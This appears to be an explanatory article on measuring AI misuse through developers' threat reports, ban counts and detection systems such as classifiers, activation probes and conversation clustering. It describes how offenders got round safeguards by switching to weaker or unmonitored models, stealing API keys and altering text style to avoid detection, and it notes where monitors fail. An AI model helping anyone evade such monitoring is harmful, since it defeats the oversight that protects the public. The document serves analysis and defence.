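# Observed misuse of deployed AI as a measure of AI safety

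## What misuse data measure and how they differ from test scores

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. People have used chatbots and coding assistants to break into company networks, run fake dating apps, spread propaganda and write software for weapons. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic try to gauge such dangers with pre-deployment tests, which measure what a model can do or tends to do before it is released. Observed misuse, by contrast, is misuse of a released system that someone has detected and recorded. The records include developers' reports on users they have banned, complaints from victims, databases of incidents, and criminal cases.

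Governments want to know how much harm AI misuse does and whether safety rules reduce it. Test scores and misuse records don't measure this directly, because each covers a different part of the process that leads to harm.

### From a model's ability to harm

The path from a model's abilities to actual damage has five steps. The model must have a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. Someone who wants to exploit that ability must gain access to it, past the developer's account checks and filters. That person must then try to use it. The attempt must succeed, which depends on the victim's defences as much as on the AI. Finally, the successful attempt must do damage.

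Pre-deployment tests mostly measure the first link. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing weapons and hacking risks. In automated assessments, a program gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials measure uplift, the extra speed, scale or skill that an offender gains from AI, by comparing a group that has access to the model with a control group that doesn't. These trials come closest to real use because they measure a person and a model together, but the researchers still choose the task and recruit the people.

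*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm follows also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and how the developer filters its answers. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes a researcher in a region it does not serve who spent weeks using its Claude models to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged their help to be limited and mainly clerical. A test of the company's best model would have overstated the help this person received. A test of a single model can also understate what offenders can do, because they sometimes use different models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

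Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turned the later links into arithmetic. For a given type of cyberattack:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, expected harm quadruples. Across the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the increase in expected harm. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as models scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. The experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count of attackers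 has no such limit. But testing a model also cannot show how many attackers there are or how often they try, whereas records of real misuse might. Murray and colleagues call capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk, and they advise against basing decisions on their own exact figures for now.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in the world. It cites a study in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some harms appeared only after release. That study concerned mistakes by models. Misuse also depends on how people who intend harm behave, which adds another unknown. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists inferring real-world harm from test results as an unsolved problem.

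Data on observed misuse cover attempts, the third link in the chain, and some records also show whether an attempt succeeded. Measured harm, such as money lost or people injured, belongs to the last link.

### Outcome measures and intermediate outcomes

An outcome measure is used to judge whether a rule or safeguard achieved its purpose. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on evaluating policy, describes a sequence from inputs (the resources and activities that go in) to outputs (what the policy delivers), outcomes (early and medium-term results) and impact (long-term results). If a law required developers to watch for users who seek help with biological weapons, the inputs would be inspectors and budgets, and the outputs would be monitoring systems. A drop in the number of people who obtain such help would be an outcome, and fewer attacks would be the impact. Most counts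 of observed misuse are intermediate outcomes, which are measures taken earlier in the causal chain and used in place of the harm itself.

Some assessments of AI rules cover the policies rather than their results. For example, the effectiveness category in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers how well a country has designed its policies and how ready it is to carry them out. According to the paper, a score in this category is not evidence that the policy caused an outcome.

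Evaluators can count harm directly where it is common. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, a paper on refineries and other hazardous plants, argued that an indicator needs enough events in a period to give a meaningful rate. An industry can track its deaths from year to year, but a single site may go many years without one, and one death there does not establish that safety is getting worse. Managers of such a site have to count something more frequent, such as leaks.

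Catastrophic misuse of AI presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties is 1% a year and that a new law halves it. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 95% with the law and 90% without it, so a decade without an attack would provide almost no evidence that the law worked.

It is better to judge AI rules by observed misuse than to wait for a successful attack. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes the same point about chemical plants, where it says discovering a weakness through a major incident is "too late and too costly". The guide adds that chance alone often decides whether a failure ends in a minor mishap or a catastrophe. A count of failures therefore holds more information than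 a count of disasters, which is why people who judge AI rules look at banned accounts, blocked requests and failed attacks.

Hopkins found three different measures in the HSE guide: the share of alarms that staff test on schedule, the share that fail when tested, and the number that fail in use. For an AI developer, the equivalents are whether it ran its safety tests, whether its safeguards failed during them, and whether they failed against a real offender, which only observed misuse can show.

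Frequent events are a useful stand-in for rare ones only if they share causes. Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an excellent record on injuries that kept people off work, but Esso managed the plant's major hazards poorly, and it later exploded. Falls and crushed fingers share few causes with gas leaks. Similarly, a decline in AI-written romance scams would be weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons, which involve different people and abilities. Statisticians have formal conditions for when an intermediate outcome can validly stand in for the final one, and these conditions are also relevant to whether tests predict misuse.

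### Stopped attempts and completed harm

A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse that it found and stopped. Such reports are collections of case studies, and cases that ended at very different points on the chain can appear side by side. Three from Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrate the range:

- A user sought help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The company's filter blocked the exchanges.
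- A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.
- Criminals whom the company suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

Counting these as three cases fairly summarizes what the company found, but it measures harm poorly because only the theft had victims.

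The wording of threat reports can hide whether a project actually stopped. In its section on conventional weapons, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. A ban cuts off access, but the project may continue. The group in Yemen had already built a set of simulation tools that did not rely on Claude. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban.

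Offenders can also complete what they set out to do and cause little harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an influence operation, meaning an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The operators built a website for a supposed expert institute in Israel, filled it with copied academic work, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, but the campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. The report discusses impact under a separate heading, as does *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) for each of its two operations, so readers don't have to infer an operation's effect from its activity.

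Developers often cannot see the harm that results from misuse. According to OpenAI, offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In a scam, for example, the developer can see the conversation with its model but not the victim's bank transfer. Developers see more when offenders hand the work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. In one theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, agents did nearly all the work, and Anthropic could report how many companies' login tokens the thieves had copied and how long it took.

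### The measurement equation

Between the misuse that happens and the number that someone publishes lie three losses:

recorded cases = true cases × detection share × publication share × share that fits the definition

True cases are all cases of misuse in a period, known or unknown. The detection share is the fraction of true cases that anyone notices, and the publication share is the fraction of detected cases that someone makes public. The last factor is the fraction of published cases that meet the record keeper's definition. For example, a database that lists only events in which harm occurred leaves out blocked requests.

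Undetected cases can distort a trend. Suppose true cases fall from 1,000 to 800 between year one and year two, while better monitoring doubles the share detected. The number of detected cases would then rise by 60%.

| | True cases | Detection share | Publication share | Share that fits the definition | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Year two | 800 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 12.8, or about 13 |

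If a new safety law both reduced misuse and improved monitoring, recorded misuse could rise by 60% while actual misuse fell by 20%. Someone who saw only the recorded totals from before and after the law might conclude that it had failed.

A count can show a trend even when the three shares in the equation are unknown, provided their product is known to have stayed the same. Working out the true number of cases requires the shares' actual values. Eight recorded cases could mean 1,000 true cases, as in the example, or 100 if the product of the shares were ten times larger. The later discussion of rates and trends covers ways to estimate the unknown shares.

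The share of crimes that police hear about varies widely by type of crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* draws on a national survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Victims or others told the police about almost half of violent offences in 2024, but the share ranged from 24% for rape and sexual assault to 73% for robbery. If the two were equally common, police would hear of about three robberies for every sexual assault. A single detection rate for all AI misuse would likewise average over types of misuse with very different rates, and recorded cases would over-represent the types that are easiest to notice.

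Companies also choose which misuse to publish. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to assess the attackers' techniques. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic selected the most notable and novel activity it had found, and it states that these cases are not typical.

A definition of misuse can be too broad as well as too narrow. The people in Anthropic's biology cases are working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. Some of those cases might not count under a definition that requires a deliberate aim to cause harm or break the law. The equation has no term for such doubtful cases, so a record with many of them can overstate how much misuse its keeper has found.

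Official crime figures show the same pattern as the invented example. ONS, Britain's Office for National Statistics, reported that robbery offences rose by 10%, to 88,282, in the year to June 2026, mainly because of better recording of robberies of business property. Robberies of personal property fell by 7%, to 57,193, so recorded business robberies must have grown by more than half. ONS cautions that changes in recording practice make police figures a better indicator of police activity than of crime trends. The same caution applies to a developer's count of banned accounts, which can rise when the company improves its detection even if offenders behave as before.

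## How developers detect misuse

No one at the developer reads most conversations with an AI model. Software checks them as they happen and flags a small share as suspicious, and investigators look into some of those. Misuse can be missed at any stage between the conversation and a ban, and the developer's count then leaves it out.

### Classifiers and probes

The first check is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmless requests and possible malware. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each a version of Claude that checks for one kind of violation while the conversation continues. On the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, classifiers check every request and whatever else the model reads, such as files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation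 with Opus 5*. When a classifier flags something, the system can steer the answer with added instructions, block it, or hand the request to an older model. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, a ban.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system acts. Choosing that threshold is hard in cybersecurity, where people who defend networks ask for much the same help as people who attack them. Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for its Fable 5 model, so the classifier blocks many harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. A count of blocked requests therefore includes a lot of legitimate work, and it changes whenever the developer moves the threshold.

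Cost also limits what developers can check. Running a second, equally capable language model over every conversation could double the cost of the service. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the deployed model's activations. These are the numbers the model already computes as it processes text, so the probe adds almost no cost. To train a probe, researchers give the model requests they have labelled as attacks or harmless, record the activations, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart.

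Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses such probes in its Gemini models. They got the best results by relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending uncertain cases to a language model. One combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But probes are less accurate on text unlike their training examples, and the paper's new methods did little to stop attackers who kept adapting. A probe's accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't reliably indicate what share of real offenders it catches.

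Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Switching to the newer system would cut flagged exchanges by 87% even if users made the same requests.

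Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same 0.05% as the system's refusal rate on harmless queries. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent because almost all traffic is harmless. For the same reason, much of what a classifier flags can be harmless, even if the classifier is very accurate.

### Patterns across conversations

Some misuse can't be detected by checking requests one at a time, because each request looks innocent on its own. For example, a user who asks an AI model to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visits.

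Anthropic built a system called Clio to study usage in bulk without staff reading the raw conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. For ordinary research, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% of them into the right categories.

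Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool to look for misuse. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorized staff may see them. In one search, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

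Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their monsters' fighting strength. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid, and had flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can reveal where the two automated systems disagree but not errors that both make.

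Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is useful for detecting spam networks but poorly suited to detecting a single case of extreme misuse. One person's request for help with a biological weapon would probably not form a group of similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent.

Two months later, Anthropic described a second method, which examines one account in depth. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, usually for a single user. Hundreds of short summaries fit into one request, so the model can detect that a user has clicked the same advertisement all day. The model's report rates the possible harm and cites example interactions, which a human reviewer reads before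 Anthropic acts against the account.

The model can flag harms that nobody listed in advance, which is how it detected attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Reviewers judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to determine whether harm was present. Excluding known testers' activity, the worst behaviour the method had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

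### Investigators and outside tips

Investigators take up the most serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from the company's detection tools, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators also compare sudden spikes in an account's activity with normal use and watch forums where hackers talk. Once they have a lead, they work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the linked accounts and may share its findings with governments and other companies.

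Outside tips can expose misuse that automated checks have missed or failed to link together. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, to earn money for the state. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges of intelligence. Without those leads, Anthropic might have recorded the scheme later or not at all.

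Each investigation also makes similar misuse easier to detect later. After a criminal used Claude's coding tool in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity. Detecting new kinds of misuse still depends on luck, tips or an alert investigator. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found a growing share of higher-risk offenders among the 832 banned cyber accounts described earlier, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

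### Why rare misuse produces false alarms

When offenders are rare, even an accurate classifier flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

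false alarms = 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious. Banning every flagged account would remove 900 offenders along with almost 100,000 innocent users, so someone has to check the accounts before any are banned.

Suppose each investigator can check 2,000 accounts a year. A team of ten that checked 20,000 of the 100,890 flagged accounts at random would find about 180 offenders, and a team of twenty would find about 360. The published count of malicious accounts would double only because the company had hired ten more people. Real teams do better than chance because they start with the most suspicious accounts, but they still find more cases when they have more time.

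A second automated check reduces the load. If it has the same error rates as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently, the results look like this:

| | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Malicious share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two checks in a row | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

One investigator could now review every flagged account within a year, but the developer would miss another 90 offenders. Assuming that the two checks err independently is also optimistic, because both may flag a security professional whom a company has hired to attack its own systems.

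Error rates for single exchanges can understate how many people a system wrongly flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if errors occurred at random. In practice, errors cluster around certain subjects, as the Dungeons & Dragons players found, so fewer users get false alarms, but some of them get many.

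The example also assumes that the true number of malicious accounts is known, but no developer has that figure. A company can review its flags to calculate how many were correct. To learn what share of offenders it missed, it would also have to examine a random sample of unflagged use.

### What ban totals include

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gave the total for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave the total for the following half-year. Two later editions of that page, from January and July 2026, extend the series to mid-2026.

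| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Rules named as grounds for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, region policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, region policy |

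The latest total is almost eight times the previous one, but this is not evidence that misuse grew eightfold. The later totals can include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and the company doesn't separate them from people who tried to cause harm. The change in the wording of the grounds came one period before the jump, so it doesn't explain the jump. More users, a wave of automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement could each have contributed.

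The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them, because one operator can run a large network of automated accounts, as in cases found using Clio, and a whole criminal group can share a single account. The 832 cyber accounts came from a period of about a year, and Anthropic banned more than 2 million accounts in 2025. Because the 832 were a selected subset, one cannot infer from these figures how many of the other bans involved serious misuse.

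Appeals give a limited check on mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. The higher share could mean that the company wrongly banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or received appeals from a different mix of users. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal, so the reversals cannot establish the error rate for all bans.

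Other developers' figures may use different units. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which accompanies figures that EU law requires, explains that the company counts actions, so removing a piece of content and closing the user's account counts as two. OpenAI files warnings under suspensions of service, so users who were only warned are counted with those who lost access. It cautions that the figures may not be comparable across services or periods. Adding them to Anthropic's totals, or ranking the two companies by them, would be meaningless.

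### What a single developer cannot see

A developer can monitor only the use that passes through its own systems. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the files needed to run it, so anyone can download it and use it on their own machine. The developer receives no record of that use and has no account to ban.

Because offenders sometimes switch between models, each developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports also described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators'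 own equipment. OpenAI learned about this only because the user shared the reports with ChatGPT. If OpenAI had seen only the refused request, its safeguards would have appeared to stop the misuse.

This kind of evidence depends on what offenders choose to type. In the same report, messages from the people running a romance scam suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers may exaggerate their results to their bosses.

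When attackers use stolen access, the misuse appears under an innocent customer's name. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters had stolen such keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A developer that counts offenders by account may miss this kind of misuse or record the victim's account as the offender's.

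Unusual behaviour can reveal a thief only if the developer has earlier activity to compare it with. Many businesses insist on zero data retention, under which the developer deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that would look for patterns across interactions and send the company a narrow safety signal while preserving zero retention.

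Anthropic at first required 30 days of storage for Fable 5, which many customers in regulated industries found difficult to accept. It then announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This should catch misuse that zero retention would hide, but cases that a customer's security team confirms and handles may never enter Anthropic's count.

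## What developers publish by choice and what the law makes them report

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from threat reports, and developers choose which cases go into them. California and the European Union now require developers to report certain incidents to officials, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. These laws mostly cover far more serious events than threat reports do.

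### Three series of reports

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and in October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. A network is a group of accounts that investigators trace to the same operation, so the figure is not a count of accounts or people. It also excludes any networks that OpenAI shut down without reporting them publicly.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic lists three earlier ones, from March, August and November 2025. The new report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

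Google's series comes from its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists. The group published an analysis in January 2025 and updated it that November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Four more editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on the group's own research, activity in Google's Gemini models, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Google can therefore learn of misuse from victims, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly start from accounts on their own services. The November 2026 edition also covers AI tools that Google didn't make.

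| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest report | February 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Frequency | About every four months from late 2024 to early 2026, then shorter posts | Three in 2025, then one after a ten-month gap | Roughly quarterly since November 2025 |
| Main subjects | Influence operations, scams, hacking, surveillance | Seven areas, from hacking to weapons | Mainly hacking, plus attempts to copy models |
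| What counts as a case | A network of accounts | An operation or group of offenders | Often an attack technique or a hacking group |
| Main evidence | Account activity, matched to posts or malware found elsewhere | Account activity, technical traces of attacks, estimates of uplift | Gemini activity, investigations of break-ins, the team's own research |

The three series can't be added together because their units differ, and one operation can appear in more than one of them. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI acknowledged that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic earlier that year was linked to the same people as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The report also describes the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI had banned once before. Anyone who adds up published cases has to decide whether to count a returning offender as a new case.

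Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. OpenAI's October 2025 cases describe who the users seemed to be, how they behaved, what the model produced for them and what effect this had. In one case, Korean-speaking users were developing malware, and their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI declined to say who the users were and found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign. Another company's report can confirm that an attack took place, but only the developer has the conversations that show what its model contributed.

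Anthropic's estimates of uplift are especially hard to check. An investigator who reads a hacker's conversations has no control group, as there would be in a human uplift trial, and so has to judge what the hacker could have done alone.

### What selected cases can show

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report. Choosing cases this way can make misuse seem to be getting worse when only the number of detected cases has changed.

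Suppose that one detected case in a thousand is severe, and that each report describes only the ten worst. A developer that detects 2,000 cases reports two severe ones and eight milder ones. Two years later it has more users and detects 10,000 cases, of which ten are severe, so it reports only severe cases. The severe share of published cases has risen from 20% to 100%, although severe cases are still 0.1% of those detected.

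The total number of severe cases rose fivefold in this example, which may well concern the police. But a reader couldn't conclude that the typical offender had become more dangerous.

Some of the trends in threat reports are open to this objection. Anthropic found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September 2026 report, and that a way of working first seen in a suspected state-sponsored campaign had spread to every class of offender it investigated. In October 2025, OpenAI had found that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing routines, and that its models had given hackers no new abilities. The difference may be real, since models improved a great deal between the two reports. But it may also reflect how Anthropic chose its cases. It picked them for novelty, and an operation run largely by AI agents is more novel than a criminal using a chatbot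 to correct an email.

Selected cases are better evidence that a kind of misuse is possible than of how often it happens, because estimating a rate requires a representative sample. A single well-documented case proves that offenders have used a model in a particular way, and ten separate operations prove that there were at least ten. Investigators at other companies can also look for the same methods without knowing how common they are.

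### Changes in what the reports cover

Anthropic sorts its September 2026 cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It has many legitimate uses, but Anthropic is concerned about people who use Claude's answers to build competing models without permission.

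Google reports the same problem. The February 2026 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's report has "distillation" in its title. In its summary, Google (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities, which it calls a type of corporate espionage.

Distillation, such as a rival training a chatbot on Claude's answers, mainly harms the developer, though it could also harm the public if the copy lacked the original's safeguards. A total that includes distillation therefore mixes harm to the public with commercial harm to the company doing the counting. According to Anthropic, only one of its cases involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, and that case was distillation, so whether the report shows any misuse of these models depends on whether distillation counts. The evidence also covers a short period, because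 Anthropic released Fable to the general public only in June 2026 and the report stops in August.

OpenAI's series of reports has changed in subject and format. Three case studies in its October 2025 report are labeled "Cyber Operation". The contents page of its February 2026 report lists scams, influence operations and an attempt at "virtual targeting", but nothing under that label. A tally by label would show hacking falling from three cases to none in four months. But Anthropic banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity during roughly the same period, so the drop more likely reflects what OpenAI chose to publish than a decline in hacking.

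After February 2026, OpenAI moved from broad collections to shorter publications on one case or theme. In June it published a report on two Chinese influence operations. Over the summer it published separate posts on a scam network in Cambodia and a Russian influence operation, and in October a post on two "false front" operations, one Russian and one Iranian. It also reissued one of the June cases on a separate page, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). That page is dated June 1, but the full report came out on June 10, so a program that collected OpenAI's posts could count the same campaign twice.

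The shorter posts can warn people sooner, since investigators don't have to hold a finished case until the next collection. But they make comparisons over time harder. A collection published every four months at least covers a fixed period and a list of subjects, so readers can easily notice when a subject is missing. When a company publishes cases one by one, readers can't tell whether a month with few posts means less misuse, unfinished investigations or a decision not to publish.

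### Developers that publish no comparable reports

In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed the threat reports of Google and Anthropic because they gave a fuller view of misuse, but large gaps remained. Through 2025, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, appear to have published no comparable series. Meta's reports on covert campaigns covered Facebook and Instagram and did not regularly describe how people misused its open-weight Llama models.

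Makers of open-weight models have a practical reason for not reporting misuse, since they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. But many of them also sell access to their models through their own websites, and could report misuse there.

These gaps skew the published record towards offenders who use American models through accounts with the developers. In October 2025, OpenAI described Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT for help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). The hackers also asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek's models. OpenAI could not confirm that they did. If they did, most of the operation may have run on a model whose developer publishes nothing about misuse.

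A company's absence from the record is therefore no guide to how safe its models are. A developer that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a worse problem than one that does neither. If governments or customers ranked companies by published cases, they would give every company a reason to publish less.

### Why developers publish

Anthropic describes disclosure as a responsibility. It hopes its reports will help other developers recognize similar activity and give governments a clearer view of new threats. The A2Z example supports the first hope, because OpenAI's investigators made the connection by reading Anthropic's report.

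Publicity may also deter offenders or disrupt their work. It can ruin an influence operation's website or fake accounts, which may have taken months to build. But "Stop News" came back after its ban, which suggests that publicity doesn't always deter offenders.

Offenders can also learn from public discussion. After many people came to treat long dashes as a sign of AI-written text, OpenAI found a scam network asking ChatGPT to leave them out or removing them by hand. A developer that explained exactly how it caught someone would help others avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold details, but it means readers have to take more on trust.

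Developers also have a commercial interest in these reports because they can use them to show that their safeguards work. In October 2025, OpenAI stressed that its models had refused openly malicious requests, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The summary that contains this ratio doesn't give the counts behind it. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, because one successful scam can cost a victim their savings, while many people who ask about a suspicious message would have ignored it anyway.

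Commercial interest can also favour alarming cases. A report that a model helped a few people do the work of a skilled team is a warning, but it also advertises the model's ability. These incentives don't make the published cases false, but they give companies reasons to choose some true cases over others, and readers can't see the ones they left out.

### The campaign against data centers

OpenAI had an unusually clear conflict of interest when it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June 2026, because the report covers propaganda against OpenAI's own industry. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC) and that OpenAI had banned.

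The company named one of them "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images claiming that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They posted these on X, often next to links to real news stories. OpenAI believes they worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. The same accounts tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

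The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticized American trade and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI was therefore one of the targets of the activity it investigated and reported.

The evidence for the data center campaign is fairly strong. OpenAI could see the operators' instructions, written in Chinese, and match the results to posts on X. The operators also uploaded a work report describing their aims and plans for avoiding detection. The evidence linking the "Tech and Tariffs" group to the false claims about stolen data is weaker. None of the accounts that made those claims appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so investigators relied on signs such as reposts of the group's material and similar creation dates. OpenAI called the connection likely. It did not say how many accounts or posts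 either campaign involved.

OpenAI assessed that the campaigns reached almost no one. It said it published its findings because the operators were testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. It compared the campaigns with earlier Chinese propaganda against rare-earth mining companies, which security researchers had documented in 2022. A developer may reasonably warn of a campaign before it succeeds. But OpenAI needs many data centers, and AI companies also cite national leadership when they seek permission to build them.

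The timing of OpenAI's report drew attention to that interest. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that industry groups were blaming China and its allies for a wave of automated posts against data centers. Opponents of the projects replied that the industry was using China to distract from genuine local opposition. Leading House Republicans had already asked the White House and the FBI about foreign influence. On the day OpenAI's report appeared, Senator Tom Cotton asked for a federal investigation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's findings matched what others in the technology industry had been saying.

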